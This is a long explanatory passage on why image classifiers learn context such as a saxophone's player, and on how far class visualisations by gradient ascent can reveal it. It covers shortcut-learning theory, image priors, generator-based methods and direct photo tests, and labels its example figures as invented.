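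The scale of the shortcut explains much of the result. A weight of 0.1 on the shortcut gives a margin of 1 wherever its sign is right, while the number equal to the label needs a weight of 1. The squares of those weights are 0.01 and 1. The model also has to fit the training examples where the shortcut is wrong, which it can do with small weights on the noise. These weights don't help on new examples because the noise is different. Puli and colleagues proved that the max-margin solution depends more on the shortcut than on the perfect feature if exceptions are rare and both the scale of the shortcut and the number of noise features are large enough.

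Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, found a similar effect that does not depend on a large shortcut. They observed that a linear model needs larger weights to separate more images by their objects, perhaps because a larger collection contains more difficult examples. The model can therefore keep its weights smaller by using context for the many typical images and fitting only the few exceptions by their objects. Let *r* be the size of the weights needed for the exceptions alone, divided by the size needed for all the images. In their simplified setting, with a context feature of +1 or −1, the weight on the context lies between 1 − 2√*r* and 1/*r* − 1. This weight is at least 0.6 if *r* is 0.04, an invented value, and at most zero if *r* is 1.

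Even when the max-margin solution gives the context no weight, training may stop long before the network reaches that solution. At the start, every example affects the weights about equally. If a context feature of +1 or −1 matches the label 90% of the time, the first steps move its weight by an average of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, compared with 1 for a perfect object feature. Later steps could undo this, but they shrink as the network's errors do. Nagarajan and colleagues showed that the relative influence of the context falls only in proportion to 1/ln *t*, where *t* is the training time. At that rate, the influence that remains after 1,000 steps doesn't halve until step 1,000,000.

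The researchers tested this on CIFAR-10 by adding lines whose colours could match or contradict the class. One training set had equal numbers of matching and contradicting images. In the other, they duplicated the matching images until these outnumbered the contradicting ones ten to one. The copies added no new pictures and left the max-margin solution unchanged, but a ResNet trained on the second set was more vulnerable to changes in the lines. An excess of typical examples can therefore increase reliance on context even if none of them contains anything new.

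### Larger networks

In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) tested whether a larger network would help, since it has room to learn both the object and the context. They trained ten-layer ResNets, from very narrow to very wide, to recognise blond hair in CelebA. To make up for the shortage of blond men, they gave each image from a rare group more weight in training. The narrowest network had an error of 25.6% on the group it classified least accurately. Networks wide enough to fit every training image had worst-group errors above 60%, although their average accuracy was better.

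One possible explanation is that a large network can memorise individual images, but training favours solutions that memorise as few as possible. Suppose the context gives the wrong answer for 100 of 1,000 training photographs and the object is unclear in 300. A network that uses the context has to memorise 100 photographs, while one that uses the object has to memorise 300, so training favours the context. But memorising those 100 exceptions does not help the network with new ones. In simulations, making the network larger did no harm when typical examples and exceptions were equally common.

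However, network size probably does not explain why a classifier learns the player along with the saxophone. Larger size did harm only when Sagawa and colleagues gave rare groups extra weight in training. Ordinary training on ImageNet cannot do this for saxophones pictured without players, because the labels do not mention players. Without the extra weight, networks of every size did badly on their worst group. Puli and colleagues' model had only 300 parameters for 1,000 examples, so a network can depend too much on a shortcut even without many spare parameters.

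### People use context too

Context is real evidence, and people use it too, so learning it is arguably not a fault in a classifier. Psychologists, educators and linguists have described problems related to shortcut learning, so Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) suggest in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that relying on shortcuts may be common to biological and artificial learners.

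Experiments confirm that surroundings affect human recognition. For *Contextual Congruency Effect in Natural Scene Categorization*, researchers pasted animals and man-made objects onto natural and man-made scenes and asked people to respond when they saw an animal. People detected 70.6% of the animals in natural scenes and 66.4% in man-made ones. They mistook 11.3% of the man-made objects for animals in man-made scenes and 14.3% in natural ones. Two monkeys doing the same task showed larger effects. One detected 77.0% of the animals in natural scenes and 66.2% in man-made ones.

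Context helps people more when an object is harder to recognise. *Viewpoint dependence and scene context effects generalize to depth rotated three-dimensional objects* reports an experiment with objects seen from usual and unusual angles, in scenes that did or did not suit them. A suitable scene improved accuracy for the unusual angles, but the researchers found no significant effect for the usual ones.

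The log-odds calculation gives the same pattern. Suppose the view of the saxophone is so clear that the instrument detector gives false alarms on only 0.0005% of other images, 100 times fewer than before. The probability is then 0.999 with a player and 0.977 without one, so the player still counts as evidence but no longer changes the answer.

The objection therefore holds if context and object go together in the new photographs as they did in training, and the classifier gives the context no more weight than that relationship justifies. The shop catalogue fails the first condition, and ResNet-18 failed the second on Waterbirds. The human experiments do little to justify rejecting a clearly visible saxophone because nobody is playing it, since context mattered most in them when the object was hard to recognise.

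## How does a class visualisation bring learned context into view?

If a classifier has learned to treat players as evidence of saxophones, making an image look more like a player raises its saxophone score. An image generated to raise that score can therefore include a player, even though the target class is only the saxophone. How clearly the player appears depends on how much it adds to the score and on choices independent of the classifier, such as the image prior and the starting image.

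### One step of the ascent

Researchers call the method activation maximisation. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, believed they were the first to use it on ImageNet classifiers. They searched for the image x that gives the largest value of

S_c(x) − R(x),

where S_c(x) is the score of class c for the image x, and R(x) is a penalty that acts as the image prior. Their penalty was the sum of the squared pixel values, multiplied by a constant λ that sets its strength. A pixel value of zero stood for the average of the training images, so the penalty grew as pixels moved away from that average.

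No formula gives the best image directly. Gradient ascent approaches it in small steps, starting from random noise or, in Simonyan and colleagues' case, from an image of zeros. Each step begins with a forward pass, in which the classifier computes its score for the current image. A backward pass then gives the derivative of the score with respect to each pixel value, which is how fast the score would rise if only that value increased. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 such values. Training uses the same backward pass to adjust the network's weights, but here the weights stay fixed and the pixels change. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, describe a step that, for a class score, amounts to

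x ← r(x + η ∂S_c/∂x),

where η is the step size and r is an operation that makes the image slightly more natural, such as a blur.

The notebook *deepdraw mixing classes* implements a version of this step. To select a class, the code starts the backward pass with a 1 for that class and a 0 for every other. It divides the derivatives by their average size before adding them to the image, so the average change per step is the same whether the derivatives are large or small. For example, if a red value is 120, its derivative is 0.0002, and the average size of the derivatives is 0.0001, then a step size of 1.5 raises the value by 1.5 × 2 = 3, to 123. The code then limits values to the normal range of 0 to 255 and blurs the image.

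### Why unconstrained ascent gives noise

Without an image prior, this procedure produces unrecognisable pictures that get very high scores. Yosinski and colleagues describe them as collections of "hacks", including extreme pixel values, fine repeating patterns and copies of small motifs with no overall structure.

One reason is that tiny changes to many pixels add up. Suppose the derivatives have an average size of 0.0001, as in the example above, and stay roughly constant over a small change. Moving each of the 150,528 values by 1 in whichever direction raises the score would add about 15 points in total. Nobody would notice a change of 1 on a scale of 255, but 15 points is close to the gap between "saxophone" at 14 and "goldfish" at −3 in the first invented example. The ascent can therefore raise the score this much without making the image look like a saxophone.

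It is less clear why the noise is so fine-grained. Yosinski and colleagues offer a tentative hypothesis based on the filters in a network's first layer. The five filters that responded to the broadest edges had an average activation of 90, while the five that responded to the finest had an average of 5.4. If the next layer combines both kinds of signal, it may need larger weights on the fine ones to give them a comparable influence. The backward pass multiplies by those same weights, so the derivatives would favour fine patterns.

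*Feature Visualization* suggests that the fine patterns also arise because many layers move their filters across the image in jumps of more than one pixel. When a filter three pixels wide moves two pixels at a time, it covers neighbouring pixels alternately once and twice, which leaves a checkerboard in the derivatives. A long enough ascent usually also draws some of what the network detects, but the fine patterns dominate the picture.

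### What the image priors remove

| Image prior | What the software does | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Decay | Multiplies every pixel value by a number slightly below 1 | Stops a few extreme pixels from dominating |
| Blurring | Averages neighbouring pixels, in every step or every few steps | Removes fine patterns, along with real edges |
| Total variation | Penalises differences between neighbouring pixels | Smooths the image but keeps edges sharper than blurring does |
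| Jitter | Shifts the image at random before each step | Cancels patterns that depend on an exact position |
| Rescaling and rotation | Resizes and turns the image slightly at random | Cancels patterns that depend on an exact size or angle |
| Clipping | Sets pixels with small values or small contributions to zero | Keeps only the strongest parts of the picture |

Jitter favours large shapes over fine patterns. Stripes one pixel wide might raise the score in one exact position, but a shift of one pixel swaps the light and dark stripes, so they lower it. Over many random shifts, the gains and losses cancel. A shape many pixels wide, such as the bell of the saxophone or the player's shoulder, still raises the score after a small shift. For most of its images, *Feature Visualization* combined shifts of up to 16 pixels with rotations of up to 5 degrees and rescaling of up to 5%, over 2,560 steps.

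Researchers can also represent the image differently. Any image is a sum of waves of brightness and colour, and in natural photographs the broad waves are much stronger than the fine ones. *Feature Visualization* adjusts these waves instead of single pixels, scaled so that the broad ones change faster. In principle, this changes the route to the best possible image but not the image itself. The ascent never quite finishes in practice, however, and it is hard to tell whether the new route is only quicker or also leads to different pictures.

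The choice of prior strongly affects how much learned context a visualisation shows. Yosinski and colleagues introduced clipping because every pixel tends to shift a little towards whatever raises the score, and they wanted to "show only the main object". Clipping tends to remove faint details such as a weakly drawn player. They tried 300 random combinations of settings and kept four that complemented each other. Three of the four include clipping, and one of those sets the 90% of pixels with the smallest contributions to zero. The combination behind most of their published pictures uses only decay and blurring, so it is a better guide to context. Even so, they picked the settings by looking for recognisable images, and an isolated saxophone is easier to recognise than one tangled up with a person.

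### Why the player appears beside the instrument

A simple model shows why the ascent draws weaker evidence along with stronger evidence. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of cues. Drawing cue *i* at strength *a*ᵢ adds *w*ᵢ*a*ᵢ to the score, where *w*ᵢ is the cue's weight, and costs a penalty of λ*a*ᵢ². The total is highest where the derivative of *w*ᵢ*a*ᵢ − λ*a*ᵢ² is zero, which gives

*a*ᵢ = *w*ᵢ / 2λ.

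The best image contains every cue in proportion to its weight.

In the invented log-odds example, a cue's weight is how much the log-odds rise when the cue is present rather than absent, which is about 9.8 for the instrument and 3.1 for the player. If λ is 4.9, the ascent draws the instrument at a strength of 1 and the player at 0.32. Changing λ makes both stronger or weaker but leaves the player at about 32% of the instrument's strength. This ratio is also the same after any number of steps, provided the ascent starts from zero and uses small, constant steps.

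The ascent keeps adding any cue that raises the score by more than the penalty, even after the picture counts as a saxophone. When the classifier labels a photograph, by contrast, a player changes the answer only if the other evidence leaves it in doubt.

But in this example, leaving out the player would lower the score minus the penalty by only about 9%, since the instrument contributes 4.9 and the player about 0.5. An additional prior that slightly favours single objects could easily outweigh that loss.

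The 32% is only an illustration, because a real network differs from the model in several ways. The penalty applies to pixels, not cues, and a player may take more pixels to draw than a saxophone. If the player incurs four times as much penalty as the saxophone for the same strength, the player's share falls to about 8%. The cues also overlap, since a network may respond to fingers on keys as a single pattern. Training can also give context more or less weight than the log-odds would, as described in the previous section.

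The ascent also follows the slope from its starting image rather than comparing all possible images, so it can settle on one arrangement and never reach a better one. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) note in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* that each step strengthens the ostriches already in a picture and starts new pieces of ostrich elsewhere. The result is often many heads without bodies. A saxophone visualisation is therefore more likely to show scattered pieces of brass and shoulder than one complete musician.

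### Maximising the score or the probability

The software could maximise the probability of "saxophone" instead of its score. A classifier turns scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which divides the exponential of one class's score by the sum of the exponentials for all classes:

P_c = exp(S_c) / Σ_k exp(S_k).

If a classifier has only three classes and gives a picture scores of 14 for "saxophone", 11 for "trombone" and −3 for "goldfish", the probability of "saxophone" is about 0.95. The software can raise that probability by making the picture more like a saxophone or less like a trombone.

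Simonyan and colleagues used the score so that the ascent would concentrate on the class itself. They also tried the probability, but the results were "not visually prominent". *Feature Visualization* likewise found that scores gave better pictures, and suggests this may also be because the softmax function makes the ascent harder. It adds that the probability can be a sensible choice with a very strong image prior, such as a learned generator.

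The two choices should also treat a player differently. A small change to the image alters the logarithm of the probability by

ΔS_c − Σ_k P_k ΔS_k,

which is the change in the saxophone score minus the average change across all classes, weighted by their current probabilities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the picture has a probability of 0.5 for "saxophone" and 0.5 for "trombone". Strengthening the player raises the saxophone score by 3.1 and the trombone score by 2.8, in proportion to the strength added. The average is 2.95, so the player contributes only 0.15. Strengthening the saxophone's own features raises the two scores by 9.8 and 2.0, which contributes 3.9. The push towards a player is now about 4% of the push towards the instrument, compared with 32% when the software maximises the score.

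The weakening would not start at once. Early in the ascent, the probability is spread over many classes that have nothing to do with musicians, so a player helps to distinguish a saxophone from an unrelated class such as a goldfish. The player might therefore appear early and then stop getting stronger. This is an inference from the formula, since neither Simonyan and colleagues nor *Feature Visualization* tested the two choices on shared context.

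Maximising the score also has a weakness, since it can bring out features that do not help the classifier tell classes apart. Adding the same amount to every class score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the training error does not directly encourage or discourage a pattern that does this. If people in a photograph raised every score equally, they could appear in the class visualisations for both "saxophone" and "goldfish" without affecting how the classifier labels anything. A player in the saxophone picture is stronger evidence of learned context if the same method, with the same settings, produces no people for unrelated classes.

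### Why a player may have no face

A player in a generated image may lack facial details, like the flesh-coloured blobs in *Peeking inside Convnets*. The blobs could be an artefact of the visualisation, or the network may never have learned the details of faces.

Missing eyes and mouths in a class visualisation could plausibly be an artefact of the method, because image priors suppress fine detail. Øygard blurs the image between steps and gradually reduces the width of the blur. Eyes and mouths are small compared with heads and shoulders, so a blur wide enough to remove noise could remove them too.

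His other pictures count against this explanation. With the same technique, he got images of dogs' heads that clearly showed even the pattern on the muzzle. About 50 of the 512 units in that layer of VGG-S seemed to respond to features of dogs. If the technique can draw a muzzle, it should be able to draw a nose for a unit that responds to noses. The comparison is imperfect because a dog's head fills the picture for a unit that detects dogs, while the best-known blob appears above a collar, in the image for a unit that seems to detect collars.

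Yosinski and colleagues' results suggest how a network can use faces without much detail. They showed live video to a network trained on ImageNet, which has no class for faces, and watched its units. One unit responded to human faces across changes in size, pose and lighting, but also to the faces of a cat and a lion. Others responded to shoulders. The researchers think the network learned such detectors because they provide useful partial information for classifying objects. A saxophone score that draws on a detector like this would rise for almost any face, so the ascent would do little to favour particular facial features.

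We could test this directly by changing the image prior while keeping the classifier fixed. If faces became clear under a weaker blur, the blobs were an artefact of the prior. If faces stayed vague while dogs came out sharp, the network probably holds little detail about faces.

### One image for many kinds of photograph

Some photographs of saxophones are close-ups of the keys, and others show a whole band. A single class visualisation can mix these views or show only one kind. *Understanding Intra-Class Knowledge Inside CNN* (Wei, Zhou and colleagues, 2015) describes the images from Simonyan and colleagues' method as composites, with parts of objects in different styles all over the picture.

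Wei and colleagues separated the styles using the layers just before the class scores. They grouped photographs of a class by unit activity in one of these layers, then ran the ascent for each group with only that group's active units switched on. For "pool table" and "orange", this gave separate pictures of quite different views. They also switched off half of the units at random, and found that the choice of units affected the picture's style more than the random starting image did. Running the ordinary method several times may therefore not be enough to reveal the variety within a class.

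The method might give one picture of a saxophone player on stage and another of a saxophone alone. But the image prior would make the first picture harder to interpret. Wei and colleagues got more natural colours by pulling each small patch of the image towards similar patches from real photographs, and for class visualisations they took those patches from photographs of the same class. Patches from saxophone photographs would include skin, shirts and stage lights, so some of the context in the result could come from the patches and not from the classifier.

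Nguyen and colleagues changed the starting image instead. Their method, multifaceted feature visualisation, records the activity of 4,096 units for each of the roughly 1,300 training photographs of a class. It reduces these numbers to two coordinates per photograph, so that similar photographs lie close together on a map, and divides the map into ten clusters. For each cluster, it averages the 15 photographs nearest the centre and starts the ascent from that blurry average. This gives ten pictures, each of which may show a different side of the class.

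Their results for "fishing reel" resemble the saxophone example, since people also photograph reels in use. Several of the pictures show reels against different backgrounds, one shows a reel beside a fish on the grass, and one shows people fishing at sea. In a separate experiment, the researchers started the ascent from a photograph of a fish, or from blends of that photograph with one of a fisherman. When the ascent produced a fish picture, it added more fish and no reels, even though it was maximising the score for "fishing reel".

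The added fish are better evidence of learned context than the people at sea. The average photograph may already have contained the outline of a fisherman, which the ascent only sharpened. The extra fish were not in the starting photograph, so the software must have added them because they raised the reel score or because the image prior favoured them. A general preference for smooth images would not favour fish in particular. The starting image still mattered, and Mordvintsev and colleagues also found that the original image influences which objects form in it. The fish may have raised the score only because the picture already looked like a catch on the grass.

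Another of Nguyen and colleagues' comparisons shows how much the picture can depend on the procedure. They developed a prior that favours the centre of the picture, and for "milk can" it produced a single can with no surroundings. When they started the same procedure from an average photograph with a blurry brown area, it produced a milk can on a table. Neither picture shows whether a table raises the milk can score, because the prior could have suppressed a table that the classifier uses, and the average photograph could have introduced one that it doesn't use.

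The ascent does not always preserve what the starting image shows, though. When it started from a stuffed or cut-open bell pepper, it produced a whole pepper. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the network may never have linked the stuffing with the class, or that whole peppers are so common in training that the ascent tends to produce them. If the same holds for saxophones, one run could easily end with a close-up of the instrument, even if a player also raises the score. A class visualisation without a player is therefore weak evidence that the classifier ignores players.

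The pictures can also look like other classes. Some photographs in the "grocery store" class show rows of fruit, and the method produced similar images. The network classified one of these as "custard apple" and another as "fig", with "grocery store" second in both cases. The method had maximised the "grocery store" score without penalising high scores for other classes.

*Feature Visualization* generates several images at once, without starting from photographs, and adds a term to the objective that rewards differences between them. For one unit, a single image suggested the top of a dog's head, with eyes. The varied set included images without eyes, which suggested that the unit responds mainly to fur. But the reward for differences can itself add unrelated details, and the article gives eyes as one example. A saxophone player who appears only under such a reward therefore needs checking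 against real photographs.

### Deeper networks

Most of these methods came from work on networks with about eight layers. Øygard found that images from GoogLeNet, a deeper network, had more detail but looked less real. The centre of a picture usually showed what the unit detects, while the edges filled with random details. This makes learned context harder to identify, because the context in a photograph is often at the edges. The appendix to *Feature Visualization* lists brass instruments among the things that units in a late GoogLeNet layer respond to, but notes that the images become harder to interpret at that layer. It describes the images from the next layer as mostly "nonsensical collages".

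Øygard hypothesised that each layer discards details that don't matter for classification, such as an object's pose. To generate an image, the ascent has to fill in those details again, and the choices made for one layer may not fit those made for another. These mismatches would build up with the number of layers. He did not test this, but it would explain why a saxophone and a player might appear together without the player holding the instrument.

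*Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) introduced MACO, a method meant to work on large modern networks without a learned model of natural images. Like *Feature Visualization*, it treats the image as a sum of waves. Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which sets where its crests fall. MACO holds the magnitudes constant and lets the ascent change only the phases, so the fine waves cannot grow to dominate the picture, even if that would raise the score. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) still recommends MACO and compares it with the older wave-based method on the class "white shark".

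There is no obvious reason for MACO to remove learned context. In the simple model of cues, fixing the picture's total strength instead of penalising it leaves the player at 32% of the instrument's strength. But the waves keep their full strength even where they have little effect on the score, so some natural-looking texture may come only from this constraint. MACO also produces a map of the parts of the generated image that matter most, which could help distinguish a player who raises the score from filler. By contrast, methods that treat background as a flaw to remove, such as VITAL, may hide context that the classifier uses.

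Other recent tools split a class into several concepts and picture each separately. Google Research's *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* describes maps of the patterns of activity inside a network, including maps for a single ImageNet class. For "sandbar", sand and water are separate concepts in a middle layer, and both count strongly towards the class. In a later layer they seem to have merged. A saxophone and its player could merge in the same way, and an image from the later layer alone would not show that they were separate in an earlier layer.

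Serre Lab's *LENS Project* website lists the main concepts a large vision model uses for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and scores each concept's importance. For "espresso", the concepts include black coffee, foam, latte art and a handle, which the site marks as a bias. The saxophone is also one of the ImageNet classes, so readers can check whether its listed concepts include a player and how important that concept is.

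## How can one tell whether the classifier uses what the image shows?

To find out whether a classifier uses the player, researchers have to add or remove a player in real photographs and measure how the saxophone score changes. A class visualisation can suggest this test but can't replace it. The image prior may have added the player, the visualisation may not show a player even if the classifier uses one, and the network may process generated images differently from photographs.

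### Generators that supply their own context

Some of the most lifelike class visualisations use a neural network as the image prior. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2016) uses a generator, a network that turns a list of numbers, called a code, into an image.

The generator learns to reconstruct photographs from ImageNet. An eight-layer classifier called CaffeNet processes each photograph, and the generator receives only the activity of CaffeNet's sixth layer. Training rewards images that match the original's pixels and produce similar activity in an earlier layer of CaffeNet. It also rewards images that another network cannot distinguish from real photographs.

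To visualise a class, the software keeps the generator and the classifier fixed and changes only the code. The generator G turns the code y into an image, and the classifier computes the class score for that image. A backward pass then runs from the score through the image to the code, and gives the change in each number that would raise the score. The software searches in this way for the code with the largest value of

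S_c(G(y)) − λ‖y‖,

where the second term is a small penalty on large codes. It also keeps each number within a range based on real photographs.

Nguyen and colleagues thought generated images could reveal what context a classifier has learned. If a unit responds to a photograph of a lawn mower on grass, the grass may or may not contribute to the response. They argue that if an image generated for "lawn mower" contains grass, as theirs did, we can be more confident that the unit has learned to respond to the grass.

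But the generator also learned from ImageNet, so it may have learned that mowers come with grass. In an invented example, one number in the code, *c*, sets the strength of both the saxophone (*c*) and the player (0.5*c*) in the image. The classifier gives the saxophone a weight of 10 and the player a weight of zero. The software raises *c* because the saxophone increases the score, and the player appears too. Changing another number in the code might remove the player, but it would not raise the score.

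Nguyen and colleagues tested how much of a picture comes from the generator. They trained three classifiers, each on 1,000 ordinary classes and 1,000 classes of altered photographs. The altered photographs had shuffled quarters for one classifier, swapped colour channels for another and blurring for the third. The same generator produced cut-up objects, wrong colours and washed-out details for the altered classes, so it does not simply impose the look of normal photographs. But none of these alterations changed which objects appear together. A closer test would be to train a classifier on photographs of saxophones without players and visualise it with the same generator. Any player in that picture would have to come from the generator.

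A lifelike player in an image is no stronger evidence that the classifier uses the player than a vague one is. Nguyen and colleagues chose their settings for image quality, and found no correlation between how recognisable an image was and how strongly it activated a unit.

### When the player is missing

Gradient ascent can miss a player who affects the classifier's output, because it may settle on a close-up of the instrument. Even a search that found the highest-scoring image could leave the player out.

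Suppose, with invented numbers, that clarity runs from 0 to 1 and the saxophone score is the larger of 10 times the instrument's clarity and 6 times the player's. An image with a perfectly clear saxophone gets the maximum score of 10, and adding a player doesn't change it. In a photograph where a music stand hides most of the saxophone, the instrument's clarity might be 0.2, and adding a clear player would raise the score from 2 to 6. This classifier relies on the player whenever the instrument is hard to see, but the ascent can reach the maximum score without drawing one.

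### Circuits that fool the visualisation

A visualisation can also show something unrelated to what the network does with photographs. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) built networks where this happens. They added a small classifier, E, that outputs 1 for a natural photograph and 0 for a generated image. The two are easy to tell apart because a visualisation starts as noise and never looks much like a photograph.

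The rest of the circuit uses E as a switch. Let F be the activity of a saxophone unit, D the activity of a goldfish unit, and *k* a number larger than either can reach. The circuit computes

B = max(0, D − *k*E),

C = max(0, F + *k*E − *k*),

A = B + C,

and A takes over as the network's saxophone output. Suppose *k* is 100 and a photograph gives F = 14 and D = 2. Since E is 1, B is zero and C is 14, so A is 14, the same as the original saxophone unit. For a generated image, E is 0, so C is zero and A equals D. Gradient ascent on the saxophone output therefore draws a goldfish.

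Geirhos and colleagues used this circuit to give every class in Inception-V1 (another name for GoogLeNet) the visualisation of a different class. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They also used a variant of the circuit to make the visualisations show the Mona Lisa.

Feature visualisations of a ResNet-50 can be manipulated without a separate classifier because gradient ascent drives units to much higher activity than photographs do. One experiment added units that stay at zero for natural images and respond only at those high levels. All 512 units in one layer then had nearly identical visualisations, and the network's accuracy did not change.

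A company could in principle use such a circuit to hide a fault from an auditor, but Geirhos and colleagues doubt that this is often plausible. Ordinary training is also unlikely to produce such a neat circuit by chance. The circuits are more useful as proof that a network's visualisations can be completely unrelated to how it behaves on photographs.

### Photographs and generated images inside a normal network

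Geirhos and colleagues then looked for a similar separation in an unmodified Inception-V1. They reasoned that a good visualisation of a cat should activate many of the same units as photographs of cats. For each layer, they compared the activity from two images using Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how similar the order of the units is when they are ranked by activity. They set the scale so that two photographs of the same class score 1 on average and two of different classes score 0.

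In the first two thirds of the layers, the visualisations scored close to 0, meaning that a generated cat was about as similar to photographs of cats as a photograph of a pizza is. Similarity increased in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that visualisations don't explain how the network processes natural images. They would accept differences in the early layers, which respond to edges and textures, but the differences continue into layers that respond to parts of objects.

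This is good evidence against treating the picture as a typical saxophone photograph, but weaker evidence about whether the classifier uses the player. The measure covers a layer's whole pattern of activity, averaged over classes, and a picture full of repeated fragments could differ from photographs in many ways unrelated to context. A unit that responds to the player's shoulders in the picture might still respond to shoulders in photographs. The higher similarity in the last layers doesn't prove much either, since the ascent directly raises a score that those layers produce.

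### What the theorem rules out

Geirhos and colleagues also proved that, for most kinds of function, knowing the highest-scoring image guarantees almost nothing about the scores of other images. In their theorem, a user sees the images with the highest and lowest possible scores, along with both scores, and must predict the score of any other image. Guessing the midpoint of the two scores is never wrong by more than half the range, and they showed that no way of interpreting the two images can guarantee a smaller error.

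In an invented example, two classifiers have the same best image, which scores 10, and the same worst image, which scores 0. One gives a photograph of an unplayed saxophone nearly 10, and the other gives it nearly 0. Someone who sees only the best and worst images must predict the same score for both classifiers. A guess of 5 is wrong by nearly 5 for both, and any other guess is further off for one of them.

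The result holds for neural networks in general and for much simpler functions, such as those that only rise or only fall as the inputs increase. A related theorem shows that the user can't even reliably tell whether a new image scores closer to the maximum or the minimum. Geirhos and colleagues found full guarantees only for constant functions and straight lines with a single input. They add that the argument extends to the real photographs that score highest, so using them instead of generated images would not restore the guarantee.

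But the theorem proves only that for nearly every function there is another with the same visualisation whose output the user would predict badly. It doesn't show that visualisations are usually wrong. Even where the theorem covers trained networks, it allows any training data, so the misleading network may be one that training on ImageNet would never produce. It also concerns the error on the image where the prediction is worst, so it doesn't settle whether a player raises the saxophone score in ordinary photographs. On a conference poster, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues recommend feature visualisation for exploring and generating hypotheses, not for confirming them.

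### Do the pictures help people make predictions?

If visualisations show what causes a unit to respond, people who have seen them should be able to predict how the unit's response changes when part of a photograph is covered. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021). They took photographs that strongly activate a unit in Inception-V1 and made two copies of each. They placed a square of 90 by 90 pixels where it reduced the unit's activity most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more, so guessing would be right half the time.

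Most participants first saw nine reference images for the unit. Depending on the group, these were generated images, real photographs that strongly activate the unit, a mixture of the two, or photographs blurred everywhere except the most important patch. A control group saw no references. Each group had 50 crowd workers, and the paper's two lead authors also did the task under every condition.

| Reference images | Crowd workers correct | Lead authors correct |
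|---|---|---|
| Generated images | 67% | 69% |
| Photographs | 67% | 73% |
| Mixture | 67% | 68% |
| Partly blurred photographs | 66% | 70% |
| None | 60% | 62% |

The generated images helped a little, but no more than the photographs. Ignoring the references and always choosing the copy where the square hides less of the main object was right 63% of the time. In an earlier experiment, the same group asked people which of two different photographs activates a unit more, and real examples helped more than generated ones.

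Zimmermann and colleagues tested units inside the network rather than class scores, and many of those units have no obvious meaning. People may do better with a class visualisation because they already know what the object is. Still, the study's task is close to predicting whether covering the player or the instrument lowers the score more, so the results give little reason to trust a viewer's prediction without checking it.

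### Knowing what to look for

Other explanation methods also work poorly when nobody suspects a particular feature. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers on images with a planted cue, such as a hospital tag on the X-rays of one class. They tested heatmaps of the important pixels, scores for concepts that the user names in advance, and rankings of the most influential training images, but not feature visualisation.

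In one experiment, 200 people rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. People who had not been told about possible spurious cues gave classifiers that relied on such a cue a median rating of 4 without an explanation and 3 with each type of explanation. They were more doubtful with an explanation, but did not clearly reject the faulty classifiers. Among people who knew about the possible cues, only those shown concept scores rejected these classifiers, giving them a median rating of 2.

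The heatmaps also often highlighted a planted tag when the classifier did not rely on it. A heatmap that highlights a saxophonist is therefore not enough to show that the classifier uses the player.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the explanations do contain the relevant information, but often in a form people can't see. They trained 100 classifiers that relied on a planted cue and 100 that did not. They then trained another network on the explanations of 140 of these classifiers to tell the two kinds apart, and tested it on the other 60. On simple pictures of shapes, it was right 72% to 83% of the time with heatmaps and 80% to 89% with influential training images, compared with 50% for guessing.

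This solves the practical problem less well than it seems to, because Cardozo and colleagues planted the cues themselves and trained a new detector for each one. Each detector therefore had examples of the fault it was meant to detect. Someone who has a single ImageNet classifier and doesn't suspect a particular cue has no such examples. A class visualisation may be more useful here, because a player in the picture at least suggests what to test.

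### Testing the player

The most direct test compares the classifier's scores for photographs of the saxophone alone, the player alone, and the two together, with everything else kept the same. It also needs a control object about the player's size, such as a floor lamp, because any large addition to a photograph may change the score. The table gives invented average scores for such a set of photographs, all taken in the same room.

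| What the photograph shows (invented scores) | "Saxophone" | "Trombone" |
|---|---|---|
| Saxophone and player | 14.0 | 11.0 |
| Saxophone and lamp | 11.0 | 8.5 |
| Saxophone alone | 12.0 | 9.0 |
| Player alone | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| Lamp alone | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Neither | 3.0 | 3.0 |

This classifier uses the player to recognize the saxophone. Adding a player to the saxophone raises the saxophone score by 2 points, while adding a lamp lowers it by 1. The score is therefore about 3 points higher with the player than with another object of the same size. Without the instrument, the difference is 4 points.

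The player raises the trombone score as well as the saxophone score. The saxophone leads the trombone by 3.0 points with a player and by 2.5 with a lamp, so the player does little to help the classifier tell the two instruments apart. If no other class scores higher, the classifier gets every saxophone right, including the unplayed ones. The player could therefore appear in this classifier's visualisation even if leaving the player out causes no mistakes.

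Pasting the saxophone into other scenes helps separate the player's effect from that of the rest of the context. If the saxophone score is high on an empty stage and low in a kitchen, the classifier may be responding to the stage. The comparison also needs a control object, because a kitchen might lower the score of anything pasted into it.

Editing a photograph can itself affect the classifier's score. Cutting out a player leaves a hole, and software that fills it in may leave traces of a human outline. Pasted objects can have sharp edges or the wrong lighting. Applying the same edits to the control object deals with part of this problem. Taking new photographs of a saxophone on a stand, with and without a person beside it, avoids editing but tests the effect of a person's presence rather than of someone playing. If the person holds the saxophone instead, they cover some of the keys, so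 the score could fall because less of the instrument is visible.

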